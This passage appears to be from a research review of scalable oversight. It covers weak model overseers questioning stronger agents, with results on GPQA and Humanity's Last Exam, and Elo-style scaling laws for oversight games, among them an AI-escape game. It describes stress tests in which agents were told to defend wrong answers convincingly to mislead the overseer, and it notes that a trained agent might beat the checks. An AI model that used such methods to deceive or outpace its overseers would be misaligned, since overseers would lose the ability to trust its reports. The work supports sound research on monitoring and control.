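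So questioning made lying more advantageous than asking nothing would have. The agents that answered questions had differently worded instructions from those that wrote a single argument, which may account for some of the fall. The models in the experiment also lied because they were told to, and a model with its own reasons to deceive may do it differently. An average can also hide rare disasters, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the questions with the worst scores.

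### Prover-verifier deliberation

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests *prover-verifier deliberation*, a questioning protocol that reports an agent's answer only if the overseer accepts it. The agent picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five subclaims and a short argument. The overseer, usually a weaker model, can accept the answer, reject it, or challenge the subclaim it finds weakest. After a challenge, the agent defends that subclaim and may change its answer. If the overseer has not reached a verdict by its twelfth turn, the answer counts as rejected.

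The protocol treats an answer as reliable only if the overseer accepts it and the agent never changed it. A person or a stronger model would have to handle the other answers. Neither the overseer nor the agent was trained for its role.

One test used GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Another used 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many fields at expert level. In September, the same three researchers, Zhang and colleagues, used the records to calculate how often the overseer had accepted wrong initial answers and how often it had accepted right ones. In the table, "accepted" means that the overseer accepted the initial answer unchanged.

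| Agent and overseer | Answers accepted | Right, if accepted | Right, if not | Wrong initial answers accepted | Right initial answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA: Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 93.5% | 51.1% | 7 of 47 | 101 of 151 |
| GPQA: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | 2 of 45 | 83 of 153 |
| GPQA: Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 |
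| Last Exam: Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% | 134 of 417 | 24 of 96 |
| Last Exam: GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% | 110 of 298 | 158 of 215 |

On GPQA, acceptance by Haiku or GPT-5.4-mini was a good sign that an answer was right, though the exact figures are less certain. In another set of runs, Haiku accepted 77% of Sonnet's answers. Of those, 84.2% were right, compared with 52.2% of the answers it didn't accept. When instructed to challenge by default, Haiku accepted 65%, of which 89.9% were right, and the models needed about six calls per question instead of three.

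High accuracy among accepted answers can be misleading when the agent is nearly always right, as it was in the Gemini pair. Almost all the accepted answers were right, but so were 90.7% of the others, and the difference could be due to chance. The overseer accepted three of the agent's eight wrong initial answers. With GPT-5.5-pro as the overseer and up to six attempts per question, the difference in accuracy grew from about 7 points to 17, and the number of calls per question rose from four to about 29.

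The problems were larger on the harder exam. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, accepted answers were right almost twice as often as the rest, but 41% of them were still wrong. Results also varied by subject. In mathematics, 76.7% of accepted answers were right, compared with 27.6% of the others. In physics, only 33.3% of accepted answers were right, compared with 18.8% of the others.

In engineering the relation reversed. Of the 16 accepted answers, 5 (31.2%) were right, compared with 5 of the other 9 (55.6%). With only 25 questions, a reversal at least this large would happen about 22% of the time if acceptance had nothing to do with correctness. This result is a reason to test each subject separately, but it is weak evidence that questioning does harm in engineering.

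Haiku's results on the exam are more worrying because they rest on more questions. It accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and only 25% of the right ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognized and accepted those it could not evaluate at all. The difference in accuracy between the answers it accepted and the rest falls just short of statistical significance, but Haiku's acceptance was clearly no reason to trust an answer. Calculating this difference requires an answer key, as Sedoc and colleagues acknowledge in their September paper, although they describe such a collapse as a warning that needs none. A developer would therefore have to check for it on labelled questions first.

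A method with no questioning did about as well on GPQA. Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet each question eight times and kept an answer only when all eight attempts agreed. This covered 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of the kept answers were right. It used about 11 calls for each answer kept, compared with about four for ordinary deliberation and nine for the version that challenges by default. Questioning and repeated sampling also caught different mistakes. The stricter overseer rejected 35 answers on which all eight attempts had agreed, and 8 of those were wrong.

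These overseers rarely obtained verifiable evidence. In one sample conversation, the question is how to design a test kit for a retrovirus, which stores its genes as RNA. The agent argues that a laboratory must first convert the RNA to DNA. The overseer objects that modern machines can read RNA directly, and the agent replies that conversion is the standard, validated practice. The overseer accepts this without consulting any source. The agent's answer is right and the overseer's objection is sensible, but an agent defending a wrong answer could have replied the same way.

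### Deliberately wrong defences

Sedoc and colleagues assumed that the agent defends the answer it believes. Their September paper drops that assumption in two stress tests on the GPQA questions. Sonnet received the correct answer to each question and had to defend a wrong one, while Haiku judged as before and was not told about the change.

Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers, or 6.1%. In the other test, Sonnet was also told that the overseer was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. Haiku then accepted 18, or 9.1%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Sonnet never switched to the correct answer in either test. Four runs counted as rejections only because the software could not read Sonnet's replies.

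Haiku accepted 7 of 47 sincere mistakes (15%), a higher rate than for the lies in the stress tests. This is probably because a capable model makes sincere mistakes on hard questions, whereas the stress tests made it lie about easy ones too. An evaluation that includes only instructed lies may therefore underestimate how many false claims an overseer will accept. Haiku also failed to accept a third of Sonnet's correct initial answers, so some of its success against lies may reflect a general tendency not to accept answers.

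Zhang and colleagues point out that testing two prompted strategies cannot establish a false-pass bound, which has to hold for every strategy. Sonnet had no chance to practise against Haiku, and an agent trained on Haiku's verdicts would probably do better.

### Separating the question from the answer

These results don't show how much the overseer's questions contributed. When Sonnet played both agent and overseer in a single call, 83.9% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with 84.2% when Haiku was the overseer. Haiku separated right from wrong answers better, by 32 points rather than 14, but the similar accuracy suggests that breaking an argument into subclaims helps even without a second model to challenge them.

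*Interrogation Protocols for AI Control* (Pramod, Khoriaty et al., 2026) found that most of a weak judge's improvement came from the question, which directed its attention, not from the agent's answer. An experiment on questioning therefore needs a condition in which the overseer writes its question but gets no reply. Without one, a researcher would credit the agent's evidence with an improvement the overseer could have made by writing down its doubt and looking again.

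Suppose that the false acceptance rate is 40% when the overseer asks nothing, 25% when it writes a question that goes unanswered, and 22% when the agent answers. Writing the question accounts for 15 points of the 18-point drop, and the answers account for only three. A developer might reasonably drop the answers, since they cost money and give a misleading agent a chance to persuade the overseer.

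A full experiment would compare six conditions:

| Condition | What the overseer has before its verdict | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| No question | The claim and the work | The starting point for the others |
| Unanswered question | The same, plus a written request | Against no question: the value of directing attention |
| Request for an explanation | The agent's account of why the claim is true | Against an unanswered question: whether explanations help or mislead |
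| Random checks | Results of checks drawn from a fixed list | Against trained requests: whether choosing checks beats drawing them |
| Untrained requests | The agent's responses and the results of any checks | Against an unanswered question: the value of asking without training |
| Trained requests | The same, for requests from a trained overseer | Against untrained requests: the value of training |

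The unanswered questions should be exactly those the trained overseer asked, so that only the answers are missing. Leaving the untrained overseer's questions unanswered as well would show whether training made the questions better at directing attention or better at obtaining evidence.

The same model should give the verdicts in every condition. Training may make an overseer a better judge without improving its questions, and if the trained model both questioned and judged, nobody could tell which skill had improved. A further run can then have the trained model do both, as it would in practice.

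Each condition should have the same budget for the overseer's reasoning, the agent's replies, running checks and any human time. Otherwise the experiment might only show that more computation helps. An overseer that asks no questions can use its budget to think longer or write its own tests.

Some of the agents should be honest and right, some sincerely mistaken, and some trying to mislead. Testing both a true and a false claim on each problem would also give the agent score difference. After training ends, the misleading agents should get time to practise against the frozen overseer on problems that aren't in the test. The results for sincere mistakes and for lies should stay separate, since Haiku's record suggests they can differ by a factor of two.

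The experiment would need about 290 false claims per condition to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false acceptance rate of 30% from one of 20%, so the eight in the Gemini pair are far too few. Using the same claims in every condition should reduce the number needed.

The reference results used to score an overseer also need checking. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) compared three model judges' verdicts on code from 35 agents with the results of each project's own tests. Another model then reviewed a sample of the changes that had failed the tests but that most judges had accepted. This reviewer could see the project's official fix but not the verdicts or test results, and it disputed the failure in 41 of 175 cases. If the reviewer was right, nearly a quarter of the apparent false acceptances in the sample were due to faulty tests. Li also randomly varied whether the judges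 saw the agent's closing message and found no sign that the message raised false acceptance. An explanation may do less harm when the judge can read the work itself, so its effect is worth measuring in each setting.

### Agents stronger than those in training

An overseer that works on the agents it trained with may fail on the next model. Li's results show how much a fixed judge's error rate can change from one agent to another. For a typical agent, two of the three judges each accepted about 66% of the failed changes, and the third accepted 40%. The third judge's rate ranged from 2% to 69% across agents, and the other two varied even more.

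Stronger agents' failures were harder to catch. On the same tasks, the judges accepted failed changes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. They also accepted more of the stronger agents' successes, but that increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling the stronger agents' successes from their failures. This is a correlation among publicly released agents, and it also held in a separate set of eight agents that used different software.

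An overseer's error rates on an old agent can't be relied on to correct its verdicts on a new one. Li tested this correction on 20 pairs of successive versions. The judges' estimates of how much the success rate had changed were off by an average of 3.8 points without correction and 19.5 with it. For example, one upgrade to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its real success rate by 0.4 points, but two judges estimated that it had risen by 8.0 and 9.6 points. Correction couldn't fix such errors because the old error rates no longer applied and the calculation magnified the discrepancy. An experiment on questioning therefore needs fresh labelled cases from each stronger agent.

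How the overseer reaches its verdict may matter more than its size. *FormalJudge* (2026) reports that ordinary model judges became less accurate as the agents they checked grew larger, and that reasoning step by step did not reliably help. It proposes using a model only to extract individual facts from the record, and a logic program to combine them into a verdict. This method stayed above 90% accurate for agents of every size tested, even when a model with 7 billion parameters judged one with 72 billion. The result comes from one benchmark of six kinds of deception, and the method depends on the model extracting the facts correctly.

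Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a way to describe the effect of a widening gap. They treat oversight as a game that either the overseer or the agent wins, and rate the players with Elo scores, as in chess. If the agent's rating in the game is *D* points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

Evenly matched players each win half the time, and an overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11.

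A lead in general ability may not produce an equal lead in the game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on people's votes on models' answers, and estimated how much each extra point adds to a player's rating in a particular game. Suppose an overseer and an agent of equal general ability are evenly matched, and the agent then gains 400 general points. If each general point adds half a point to the agent's game rating, its lead in the game, *D*, is 200 and the overseer's chance of winning falls to 24%. The chance stays at 50% if the extra general points don't raise the agent's game rating.

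The researchers fitted these relationships for four games. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained no advantage. In a game about hiding malicious code in a program, general ability helped the agent more than the overseer because stronger agents more often wrote malicious code that worked, though their working attempts were no harder to spot.

| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight at a 400-point gap |
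|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI's escape in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers where that helps, with each model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The debate result is hardly better than the others, since a judge who guesses wins half the time. The games are simple, the agents misbehaved because their prompts told them to, and none of the four games has an overseer question a single agent about its work. The percentages therefore do not predict how well such questioning would work.

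The method could still show whether training gives an overseer a lasting advantage. Suppose training adds 100 points to the overseer's rating in the game. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 64% against an evenly matched agent, but only from 9% to 15% against an agent that started 400 points ahead. To keep up, the overseer would have to gain more points than the agent from the same increase in general ability. Testing against only one agent could not show whether training adds a fixed number of points or makes the overseer's rating rise faster as its general ability increases.

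The experiment should pair several overseers with several agents, so that the same capability gap occurs with different overseers. Otherwise, a weak overseer's failures could be mistaken for the effect of a large gap. Wang compared 12 pairings and found that a judge's own skill predicted its resistance better than its lead over the agent did, which suggests that experiments shouldn't study the gap alone.

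### What tests with models cannot show about people

Zhang and colleagues' simulations cannot show how reliably people carry out checks, because a model playing the overseer does not get tired, worry about blame or run short of time. Models also differ from people in which checks they can do easily. A request for the output of 300 tests may suit a model that can read it in seconds but be useless to a person who has to look through it by hand.

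People can be unreliable even when each check is small. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each person saw only one step of an argument. The participants caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

More checking could make human oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a system that refers some of an agent's actions to a person who becomes less careful as the workload grows. Referring too few actions lets dangerous ones through, but referring too many leads the person to approve everything, so the safest rate lies in between. That conclusion follows from the assumption about fatigue, which nobody has yet fitted to real reviewers. A trained overseer that sends a person every doubtful piece of evidence could run into the same problem, and a test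 with models alone would not detect it.

Zhang and colleagues propose a study with human participants that would compare three ways of reviewing the same claims. One group would check each claim as a whole, a second would do small checks using a fixed set of evidence, and a third would do the same small checks but have to request the evidence. All three would have the same tools and total time, including time spent choosing questions and finding records, and the researchers would randomly assign participants within each level of expertise. Comparing the first two groups would show whether small checks help, and comparing the last two would show whether requesting evidence adds anything. The researchers would also record each request, response and check. If a participant accepted a false claim, the researchers could see whether that person had requested the wrong evidence, not received what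 they requested, or misread the decisive evidence.
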